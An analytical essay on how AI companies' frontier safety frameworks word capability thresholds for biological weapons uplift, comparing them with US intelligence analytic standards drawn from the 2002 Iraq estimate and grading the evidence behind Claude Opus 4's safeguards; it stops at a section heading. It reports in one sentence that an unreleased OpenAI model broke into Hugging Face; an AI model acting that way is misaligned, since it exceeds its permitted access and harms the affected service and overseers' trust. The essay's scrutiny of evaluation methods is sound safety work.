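# Vague capability thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks, and whether intelligence-analysis standards can make them checkable

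## What capability thresholds say and what they leave undefined

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's policy for finding and managing severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months, and about a dozen companies now have one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

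Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are described levels of model ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards or some other action. In the standard example, the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing a model that can significantly help a person without specialist training make a biological weapon. These safeguards include filters that block dangerous questions and answers, limits on who may use the model, monitoring for misuse, and security against theft of the model.

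Staff run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. They may give it exam questions on laboratory biology, have experts try to extract help with a weapon from it, or run a trial in which some novices work with the model and others without it. The trial measures uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with a stated set of other resources, called the baseline. The company then weighs the results and records a threshold determination, its judgement of whether the model has reached the threshold.

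The company writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has reached it, and that decision depends on words like "meaningful" and "significant". Intelligence agencies also have to judge mixed and incomplete evidence, and US agencies follow written analytic standards when they do. Whether such standards could make a company's decision checkable depends first on what the thresholds contain.

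### From a determination to an action

OpenAI defines two capability levels. A model that reaches "High" in some area needs safeguards before release, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. Because it treated both as High in biology and chemistry, it gave them the same safeguards as their predecessors.

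Anthropic used to link thresholds to measures just as tightly, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) loosens the link. For each threshold, it lists the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and a more ambitious set it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to meeting the industry-wide set on its own.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has compared different kinds of threshold in a series of briefs. Developers can easily measure the computing power that went into a model, but it is a poor guide to danger because better algorithms can produce a risky model with less of it. A risk threshold (a limit stated as a probability of a harm of given severity) comes closest to what people care about, but nobody has the accident data to estimate such probabilities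 well. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) therefore describes capability thresholds as a compromise, since they are easier to measure than risk and closer to harm than computing power. They are easier to measure, however, only if the ability is described clearly enough for a test to settle whether a model has it.

### Six wordings

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, lists the biological thresholds of the Forum's members as of May 2025. The entries below for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta describe that wording, which the companies may have changed since. Where the brief gives no baseline for Microsoft and Meta, the entry comes from the Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published a month later. Anthropic has two rows because it has rewritten its threshold.

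| Company and date of text | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with | To do what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | People with a basic science background, funding and up to a year | "significantly assist" | Online resources of 2023 | Obtain, produce or deploy a weapon |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "significantly help" | Not stated | Create or obtain, and deploy, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
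| OpenAI (High), April 2025 | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools of 2021 | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| Google DeepMind, May 2025 | A "low-resourced actor" | "significantly assist", for a "substantial increase" in ability | Not stated | Cause a mass casualty event |
| Microsoft (High), May 2025 | A medium-skilled actor, for example with a science education | "meaningful uplift" | Tools and information now available, including openly downloadable models | Develop and deliver a known threat |
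| Amazon, May 2025 | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | "material uplift" | Other public research or tools | "Reliably" produce and deploy a weapon |
| Meta, May 2025 | Small cells of low or moderate skill | Enough capability to succeed | Existing tools, including other companies' models | Carry out complex chemical and biological work |

As far as the public record shows, OpenAI's row is still current, but it may not be for long. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and another, Astra, looked close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 thresholds in *Path to Astra*.

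According to the Frontier Model Forum, all six companies consider whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. They do agree at that level of generality, but the differences in wording matter. A model that helps people make a weapon but not release it would cross OpenAI's threshold and might not cross Amazon's. Anthropic's threshold has changed on the same point. In 2025, help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying a weapon was enough, but the 2026 text, read literally, requires help with deploying it as well.

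### One sentence taken apart

OpenAI's High threshold is among the more carefully defined of the six, so it is a fair one to criticize. A model reaches it if it enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats by giving them meaningful help beyond what they could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

OpenAI's novice has a basic relevant technical background. That describes both a second-year biology student and a retired laboratory technician, who would not do equally well at growing a virus. OpenAI also doesn't specify the novice's budget, deadline, colleagues or laboratory. These conditions matter a lot because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, information alone may not get anyone past the practical obstacles of finding a laboratory and dangerous materials. Anthropic's 2025 wording specified a year of time and assumed funding, but its 2026 wording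 drops both.

The thresholds also leave undefined how large the effect must be. In a hypothetical trial, 5 in 100 novices could finish a hard piece of laboratory work with the tools available in 2021, and 10 in 100 could do it with the model. The model doubled the success rate, but the increase was only five percentage points, and 90 in 100 still failed. A company could honestly call this effect either meaningful or marginal.

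The word "enables" also leaves the required success rate undefined. It is unclear whether a model enables novices to create a threat if one in ten succeeds, or only if most do. Amazon's "reliably" and the "consistently" in one of the Meta threat scenarios in the Forum's table are more specific, but neither gives a rate. The part of the work that counts as creating a threat is not obvious either. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the 2025 text, says it is unclear what the capability at this level is about.

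None of the six wordings contains a rule for how much evidence is enough. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to rely on several evaluations together, because a single one will rarely settle the matter. It lists five kinds of task on which strong performance would be a warning sign:

- reasoning about new or known threats at an expert's level
- helping to acquire materials and equipment
- helping with design, for instance by fixing a failing protocol
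- helping with release
- doing biological research autonomously

The Forum does not say what to conclude if a model does well on three of the five, and admits that "it remains unclear which precise combination of evidence is needed". The conclusion also depends heavily on where the burden of proof lies. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required a positive case that a model was far enough *below* a threshold. A company that asks whether it has shown the model to be safe will often decide differently from one that asks whether it has shown the model to be dangerous, even with the same test results.

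The frameworks are clear about who decides. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. All of these people are employees or board members of the company that wants to sell the model.

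### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can change how much a model is judged to help, even when everyone agrees on the test results. In the invented trial described earlier, 5 people in 100 succeeded with the tools of 2021 and 10 in 100 with the new model. If 9 in 100 succeed with a rival's model that is already on the market, the new model helps five more people in every hundred when compared with the 2021 tools, but one more when compared with the rival's model.

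If the baseline moves with the market, each company in turn can release a model slightly more helpful than the last and correctly report a trivial uplift, while the number of people able to make a weapon keeps rising. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and adds that one careless developer can shift the baseline for everybody else. A baseline fixed at a given year prevents risk creep. If OpenAI measures from 2021, it counts all the uplift since then, including any that rivals' models already provide.

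Fixed baselines also have drawbacks. Some of the change since 2021 has nothing to do with AI, but a comparison with that year attributes all of it to the newest model. A company that holds itself to an old standard while others do not may fall behind without making anyone safer. It is also hard to give a control group the internet of 2021, because the search engines and reference tools that people now use have AI built into them. The Forum leaves open whether to use a fixed baseline.

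Several companies use both kinds of comparison at different stages. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is High, but it may relax its safeguard requirements if a competitor has released an equally capable model without comparable protections. It must first confirm that this does not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk, disclose the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor. Google's 2025 text made its adoption of some measures depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon considered existing tools when assessing the model itself.

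Anthropic had the clearest fixed baseline, the online resources of 2023, but has mostly dropped it. The year still appears in a footnote to a different threshold, for *novel* weapons, where Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. That baseline gives the imagined attacker more help than the old one did, because it includes those models. Anthropic has, however, added a check on arguments about rivals' models. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must explicitly approve the company's risk report.

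### Vague words and unknown facts

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own association, writes that all thresholds qualify uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", although Meta's threshold in the Forum's own table uses none of these words. The Forum acknowledges that "significant" is ambiguous, so developers must judge how much uplift is acceptable, and that this subjectivity makes it hard to compare results across companies. It suggests that the industry might agree on a definition. The Forum itself describes the threshold as help that "meaningfully reduces" the expertise, resources or time an attacker needs, which names the right quantities but gives no amount for any of them.

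Vagueness is easy to confuse with uncertainty, but the two need different treatment. If the invented trial were perfect, everybody would know that the true rates were 5 in 100 and 10 in 100, but people could still disagree about whether the help was meaningful. More testing would not settle that disagreement, because it is about what "meaningful" means. If OpenAI had instead set the line at a doubling of the success rate, the wording would be clear, but forty participants would be too few to distinguish a real doubling from luck, so more testing would be needed.

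Anthropic ran into both problems at once. When it explained the third version of its policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models had clearly come near some thresholds, but it could not tell whether they had passed them. Its main example of this "zone of ambiguity" was biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a long trial in a real laboratory. Those results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

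Anthropic attributes the ambiguity in its results to uncertainty arising from an immature science of evaluation. That is surely part of the explanation, but some of the ambiguity came from the threshold itself. A laboratory trial can only settle whether a model "significantly" helps novices if someone has said beforehand what result would count as significant, and the published threshold contained no such figure.

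For ordinary weapons, Anthropic's July 2026 text keeps "significantly" but drops the baseline and the time limit. The threshold for novel weapons has become much more concrete. A model now meets it if it can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Footnotes give orders of magnitude: hundreds of specialists, millions of dollars, and consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. These are examples, not limits, but a second reader could at least dispute them.

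### Twelve frameworks scored

SaferAI, a group that assesses AI companies' risk management, has made the most detailed count of how widespread the problem is beyond these six companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

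The result most relevant to thresholds is that every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it is willing to accept. Meta scored highest, at 22%, for describing the specific catastrophes it aims to prevent. No company combined the severity of a harm with a probability it would tolerate. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on quantifying their thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues cite "meaningful uplift" as the typical undefined phrase. Some thresholds do include numbers. For example, OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself includes a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

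Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so these percentages do not measure what companies do. A company can score badly because its document is thin even if its practices are good, or score well on promises it ignores. The researchers checked whether each commitment was present, not how good it was. The benchmark is deliberately aspirational and draws on industries with decades of accidents to learn from. The scale also uses vague terms, such as "partially" addressed for 25% and "moderately" addressed for 50%. The researchers acknowledge this, and they published their reasoning for all 780 scores so that others can disagree with it.

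The study also warrants caution because it covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced, and because SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

The study's comparison of the median company with the best existing practice is more reliable than its raw scores. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. That figure rests on the same judgements as the raw scores, but it does not depend on holding AI companies to the standards of nuclear power, because at least one AI company has already written down each practice it counts. For risk analysis, which includes thresholds, the equivalent figure is only 39%, because there is less good practice to copy.

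### The case for loose wording

Companies have reasons other than evasion for writing thresholds loosely. Anthropic's record is the most instructive, because the company began with tighter rules and found that some were bad.

Anthropic's first policy called for using 1% of a model's training compute on elicitation, the effort to bring out the model's best performance, and for a sixfold safety buffer between tested models and dangerous ones. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped both figures, saying that such methods go out of date and that nobody could yet say how large the buffer should be. It also dropped pre-specified tests, since a fixed test can miss a new danger or give a warning far too early. At the same time, it downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt without human help. Anthropic had adopted that threshold partly as a placeholder while it learned more about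 the threat, and later concluded that the abilities it had described did not require the stronger safeguards.

The biology results also support this argument. If Anthropic had defined its threshold in 2023 as a score on quick tests of biological knowledge, its models would have crossed it by now, but that would have shown very little about whether a novice could make a weapon. A precise threshold based on the wrong measure is useless, and it can do harm by pushing a company to spend its effort on that measure. Anthropic has since had trouble defining a numerical threshold for AI research, based on a doubling in the pace of progress, and has revised the wording twice in 2026 as a result.

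This seems to me a strong argument against freezing a test into a policy.

The need to keep changing tests is a much weaker argument for leaving the rest of a threshold undefined than for leaving the tests open. A company can specify which people it has in mind, how long they have, what they are compared with, what success rate would worry it and what kinds of evidence it will count, and still change its tests every month. Anthropic's 2025 wording specified some of these details in one sentence.

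Flexibility also makes thresholds less useful and harder for outsiders to check. The Frontier Model Forum justifies thresholds by the need to settle standards before a company is under pressure to decide, and a company that works out what "significant" means only after seeing the test results loses much of that benefit. Outsiders then struggle to tell whether it is honestly adapting its standards or retreating from them. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, included specific capability thresholds in its draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. xAI may have had a good technical reason for the change, but readers of the final text have no way to find out. Anthropic concedes that under flexible standards, one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ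 greatly from another's, and it would like third parties to judge which arguments are adequate.

In the companies' favour, Anthropic has so far applied the safeguards when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. It reports that the cost of those safeguards was reasonable, but warns that this may not hold at higher levels, where some protections might be impossible for one company to provide. The consequences can be severe at OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology, where its framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards for a model at that level. To decide whether a model has reached the threshold, OpenAI would have to judge whether an expert could use it to develop a "highly dangerous" new threat.

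## The 2002 Iraq weapons estimate and the standards that followed

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies judged whether Saddam Hussein's government had chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes in a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint written view for senior officials. The estimate closely resembled a threshold determination, because experts judged a dangerous capability from thin and mixed evidence, and other people acted on what they wrote. The estimate was wrong, and two official inquiries examined the sources and internal messages to find out why.

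According to the declassified *Key Judgments* (2002), Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, probably held between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical agents, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The agencies had high confidence in the biological claim and moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the war, the US-led Iraq Survey Group found no stocks of biological agents and no attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme after 1991. The WMD Commission, appointed by the president, concluded in its *Case Study* (2005) that the range of Iraq's missiles was just about the only thing the agencies had got right.

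### Curveball

The biological judgement depended almost entirely on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants. The foreign service would not let US officers question him, but it passed his information to the Pentagon's human-intelligence service, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The Pentagon service did not try to check his reliability, because it saw itself as a "conduit" and thought analysts were responsible for judging credibility. The analysts trusted him largely because his account was detailed and technically feasible.

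They had several reasons for doubt. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of Curveball's behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it still believed much of his reporting. Images of one site also showed a wall across the path that he said the mobile plants used. Analysts speculated that the wall was a temporary structure Iraq had put up to deceive them.

Readers of the estimate learned none of this. It attributed the mobile plants to multiple sources, but the three sources other than Curveball had supplied only one report each, and the Pentagon service had already declared one of them a fabricator without withdrawing his report. The estimate also called Curveball "credible". According to the WMD Commission, the drafters apparently meant only that his story was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have taken the word as a judgement of Curveball himself.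 The CIA withdrew Curveball's reporting in May 2004.

An AI company can make the same mistake, even if nobody lies, by counting ten test scores as ten separate pieces of evidence when all ten tests draw on the same bank of questions. A flaw in that bank affects all ten scores.

### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA believed they were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's best nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely to be casings for an 81-millimetre rocket. Everyone agreed the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and on that basis many analysts treated the purchase as evidence of a nuclear programme.

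The agencies could have found out more about the tubes, which had exactly the same dimensions as those in a rocket Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Army's specialists said the tubes were "highly unlikely" to be for rockets, without knowing that rocket's dimensions. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket Iraq had copied, but the agency refused because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges. When Iraq said they were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, and by then almost no evidence could have counted against the centrifuge theory.

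The CIA also ran its own tests on the tubes without inviting the Energy Department's experts. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) quotes a CIA analyst explaining, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

The estimate included dissents. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme, and it declined to predict when Iraq might have a bomb. Air Force intelligence thought Iraq's small drones were mainly for reconnaissance, not for spreading biological agents. The Energy Department rejected the centrifuge theory but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because of a supposed uranium deal with Niger that turned out to rest on forged documents. The department's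 analyst denied any political pressure, but told the WMD Commission that the department had not wanted to say just before a war that Iraq wasn't rebuilding the programme. *Key Judgments* records no dissent from the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

### What the inquiries found

The Senate committee concluded that most of the major judgements either overstated the underlying reports or had no support in them. The agencies printed the final text on 1 October 2002, eight days after circulating the first draft, with no outside review. A senior official told the committee that outside experts would only have been an "amen chorus".

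Neither inquiry found that political pressure had changed the judgements. Both blamed poor methods, including what they called layering, where analysts build one judgement on another without carrying over the uncertainty in the first. For example, the estimate said that Iraq had added much of its chemical stockpile in the past year. Analysts based that claim on images that seemed to show Iraq moving chemical munitions, which they read that way partly because they saw a particular kind of tanker truck. Satellite collection had also more than doubled, and analysts didn't know how much it had grown, so some of the apparent increase in activity may have come from more photography. An AI company that tests each new model harder than the last could similarly mistake better elicitation for a jump in ability.

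The WMD Commission also criticized the agencies for shifting the burden of proof. Analysts started with a reasonable suspicion based on Iraq's past behaviour, but ended up requiring proof that Iraq did not have weapons. Anthropic's 2024 rule, which required a positive case that a model was below a threshold, looks similar, but the commission distinguished between policy and analysis. US policy required Iraq to show that it had disarmed, and the commission objected to analysts applying a similar burden when estimating what was true.

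The same distinction makes a precautionary designation defensible. A company can reasonably apply safeguards because it cannot show that a model is under a threshold, provided that it records this reason and does not claim that the model is over the threshold. The Iraq analysts leaned towards the worst case because US troops would soon face whatever weapons Iraq had, but they didn't tell their readers that they had done so.

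Better methods might not have produced the right answer. Only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to disarm, and the commission accepts that doubts would have remained even if the US had recruited one of them. It argues that the agencies should still have been "less wrong" and more candid about what they did not know. The estimate stated twice that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but did not say until page 13 that the agencies knew less about the programme than they had before the 1991 Gulf War.

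### From the reform act to ICD 203

Congress acted before the commission reported. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 required the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to make someone responsible for the quality of finished analysis. As ODNI quotes the law, analysis had to be timely, objective, independent of political considerations and based on all available sources, and to use "the standards of proper analytic tradecraft". The director issued those standards as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) on 21 June 2007, according to the Federation of American Scientists notice *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*.

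The version of ICD 203 in force is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), signed on 2 January of that year and amended twice since. The first amendment changed the role of the ombuds, an official who hears complaints about bias and politicization. It is dated 21 January 2022, which must be a mistake, because it cites a memorandum from August of that year. The second amendment, undated in the published text, requires annual training. FAS's list of directives includes 2025 changes to other directives but still shows the 2015 version of ICD 203.

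The directive has five analytic standards. Each suggests a question about an AI company's threshold determination:

- Analysis must be objective. Did staff look seriously at evidence against the answer they expected?
- It must be independent of political considerations. Would the company have reached the same judgement if no product launch had depended on it?
- It must be timely. Did staff finish the determination while it could still change the decision to release the model?
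- It must use all available sources. Which tests, incidents or outside findings did the company leave out, and what does it still not know?
- It must follow nine standards of tradecraft, meaning the working methods of analysis. Does the written record show how staff applied them?

The nine tradecraft standards are more specific.

| What analysts must do | Question about a threshold determination |
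|---|---|
| Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods | Who designed and ran each test, on which version of the model, and with how much elicitation? |
| Express and explain uncertainty | How likely is it that the model is over the threshold, and how sound is the evidence? |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgements | Which statements are results, and which are assumptions, such as that a written test predicts laboratory work? |
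| Analyse alternatives | What else could explain the results, such as weak elicitation or test questions in the training data? |
| Be relevant to the reader and address implications | What do the results mean for the safeguards the company is choosing between? |
| Argue clearly and logically | Does the conclusion follow from the evidence, and what does the company take "meaningful" to mean? |
| Explain changes in judgement, or consistency with earlier ones | If the answer differs from the last model's, did the evidence change or did the reading of the threshold? |
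| Make accurate judgements | Is the claim clear enough that later evidence could show it to be wrong? |
| Use visual information where it helps | Would a chart of the results, the baseline and the margin of error show how close the model is? |

Under the standard on accuracy, analysts should also not avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. A company that writes only that it "cannot rule out" a capability has avoided one. That statement may be enough to justify safeguards, but under ICD 203 the company would also have to estimate how likely the capability is.

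### Likelihood, confidence and sources

ODNI requires analysts who express a likelihood in words to use one of two sets of terms, both of which correspond to the same seven probability ranges.

| First set of terms | Second set of terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
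| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale is coarse. A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief argues that it invites miscalculation and misunderstanding, and proposes a replacement. The bottom of the scale is a particular problem for AI companies, because a 4% chance that a model could help a novice kill thousands of people counts as "almost no chance", and there is no term for anything below 1%. A company would do better to give the number as well as the term.

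Confidence is separate from likelihood. It describes how good the basis for a judgement is, which depends on the amount and quality of the evidence, the reasoning and the analyst's understanding of the subject. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. Someone who knows nothing about two football teams might also give each a 50% chance of winning, but with low confidence, because one piece of news could change the figure sharply. ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers do not confuse them.

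The 2002 estimate expressed high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, although the evidence was very weak. It gave no probability, so readers could not tell whether "high confidence" meant that the claim was almost certainly true, that the evidence was strong, or both.

A separate ODNI directive, ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, sets the sourcing rules for analysis that agencies circulate. It replaced a version from October 2007. ICD 203 directs analysts to use the source descriptors in ICD 206, which are short accounts of the factors that affect a source's quality and credibility. These include the source's access, motives, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information, and whether someone may be trying to deceive the analyst. Some intelligence services condense this kind of description into a letter for the source and a number for the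 information.

ICD 203 also strongly encourages source summary statements, which assess the evidence as a whole and identify the sources that matter most to the main judgements. An accurate summary in 2002 would have shown that the claim about mobile plants depended mainly on one defector whom US officers had not been allowed to question. A summary for a threshold determination might show that the conclusion depends mainly on one trial that the company designed and paid for.

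### What the standards leave open

ICD 203 does not specify how likely or dangerous something must be before anyone acts. Analysts estimate what is true and explain the implications, and policymakers decide what to do. An AI company that followed the directive perfectly would still have to choose its own threshold and response. Two companies could agree that a model has a 30% chance of doubling novices' success rate and still disagree about whether to release it.

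ICD 203 does not define "meaningful uplift" either. It requires unambiguous language, so a company following it would have to say what it meant by the phrase. Outsiders could then object to the definition, but they could not use ICD 203 to determine whether it was right.

### Judging a rival and judging yourself

An obvious objection to using these standards is that ODNI wrote them for a different job. Intelligence analysts study adversaries who hide things, and they often cannot get more evidence. An AI company has the model and can usually run another test. Its main problem is a conflict of interest, because it profits if the model is judged safe, and the ODNI rule about political considerations does not mention commercial pressure.

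The difference is smaller than it looks. The dispute over the tubes was mostly technical, and the WMD Commission stresses that the critical facts were "known or knowable". The agencies had samples of the seized tubes and could test them. They went wrong because they were attached to a conclusion and stopped looking for evidence against it. Staff who have spent a year building an AI model can make the same mistake, even without financial pressure.

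Companies and universities already apply similar standards, as speakers discussed at the *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020). In 2025 the CIA used ICD 203 to review the intelligence community's own earlier assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. The CIA criticized the assessment's speed and sourcing but found it consistent with the directive, according to an opinion article, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Tulsi Gabbard abandoned intelligence standards with Obama treason allegation* (2025). Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, later accused the people behind the assessment of conspiracy.

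The conflict of interest is still a serious problem, and good writing rules alone will not solve it. The intelligence agencies have other checks as well. ODNI reviews analysis from across the agencies and reports its findings to Congress, and its ombuds can look into complaints. The agencies also have rivals with their own experts and bosses. In 2002, the best judgements about the tubes came from the State and Energy departments, which did not answer to the CIA. ICD 203 now requires analysts to tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. An AI company with only one team assessing a model has no comparable source of internal disagreement.

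## Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons: grading the evidence

The first of ICD 203's tradecraft standards requires analysts to describe how good and how credible their sources are. Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025, shows how hard that is when the sources are mostly tests. Outsiders also have more evidence to examine for this decision than for most others like it. Of the seven companies in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic reported a trial in which people worked with and without its model.

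### The decision

Anthropic released Opus 4 with safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which include filters against help with biological weapons and better security against theft. It worded the ASL-3 threshold in two ways. The official text, in a footnote to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), covers a model that can significantly assist people with basic science backgrounds in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Elsewhere, the same report and the system card (the technical document that accompanies a model) refer to helping such people "create/obtain and deploy" the weapons. Anthropic was therefore already using the "and" of the 2026 policy a year earlier, while the official text still had "or".

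Anthropic distinguishes between rule-out tests and rule-in tests. If a model does badly on a rule-out test, the company can be confident that the model is below the threshold. A rule-in test can show that a model is above the threshold, but it is harder to run and usually needs human participants. Anthropic concentrated on rule-out tests for Opus 4. Doing well on a rule-out test removes a reason for calling the model safe, but does not show that the model is dangerous.

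Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out ASL-3 but could rule out ASL-4, the next level up. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution and said it might go back to the older ones if further study showed they were enough.

Readers can infer less about the strength of the evidence from the choice of safeguards than it seems, because Anthropic had already decided, after releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before they were required and to start improving them early.

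### The results and the cut-offs

Anthropic combined several kinds of evidence. The table lists five of the main items, with the cut-offs and results from the system card. In red-teaming here, biosecurity experts try to get dangerous help out of the model.

| Evidence | Anthropic's cut-off | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of people writing a plan | Acceptable at 2.8 times the control group's score or less; significant added risk at 5 times or more | 2.53 times |
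| Expert red-teaming | No fixed cut-off | Substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but still critical errors |
| Two long virology tasks for the model alone | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above it, as Sonnet 3.7 already was |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | As good as experts on more than 80% of them | Better than experts on 17 |

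In the trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. Other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. The group with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released at the same time, averaged 42%. Every participant made critical errors.

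The ratio of 2.53 is below Anthropic's cut-off of 2.8, so Anthropic could have counted the trial as reassuring. Instead, it wrote that the result was "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. That was the right reading, because the ratio is imprecise. Anthropic gives each average with a margin of 13 points. If that margin describes the spread of scores among about nine people in each group, a rough 95% range for the ratio runs from 1.8 to 3.6. The ratio also depends heavily on the small control group. If that group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same score for Opus 4 would have given a ratio of almost 2.9.

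No model could have reached the upper cut-off in this trial, because it was set at five times the unassisted group's score of 25%, which is 125%. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a commentary on the release, points this out and quotes a reply, evidently from inside the company, that the metric "is a bit weird in the way it caps out". Anthropic also had an alternative cut-off, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the assisted group's own score, 80% would have been enough. If it means the gap between the two groups, the assisted group would have needed 105%, and the trial could never have shown that a model was over the threshold.

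Opus 4 passed the rule-in cut-off on one of the virology tasks, but Anthropic writes only that the results on the two tasks increased its concern. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, which put it in the middle zone where Anthropic's rule calls for more evaluation. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold. Sonnet 4's other results, including a ratio of 1.70 in the trial, support that conclusion, but the trial participants used an early version that was probably less capable than the one Anthropic released.

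Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, ask how Anthropic got from results like these to its conclusion. The cut-offs don't explain it, because they support different conclusions and Anthropic gives no rule for combining them. Anthropic admits it is not sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world, and that its best estimates depend on a probabilistic model. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, described a novice trying to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and said the company's modelling suggested that "this might be possible". A reader can't tell whether "might" means one chance in three or one in a thousand.

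The evidence was also narrower than the threshold, which covers four kinds of weapon. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons evaluations of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it received only high-level results from the US National Nuclear Security Administration.

### How the thresholds and ratings changed by August 2026

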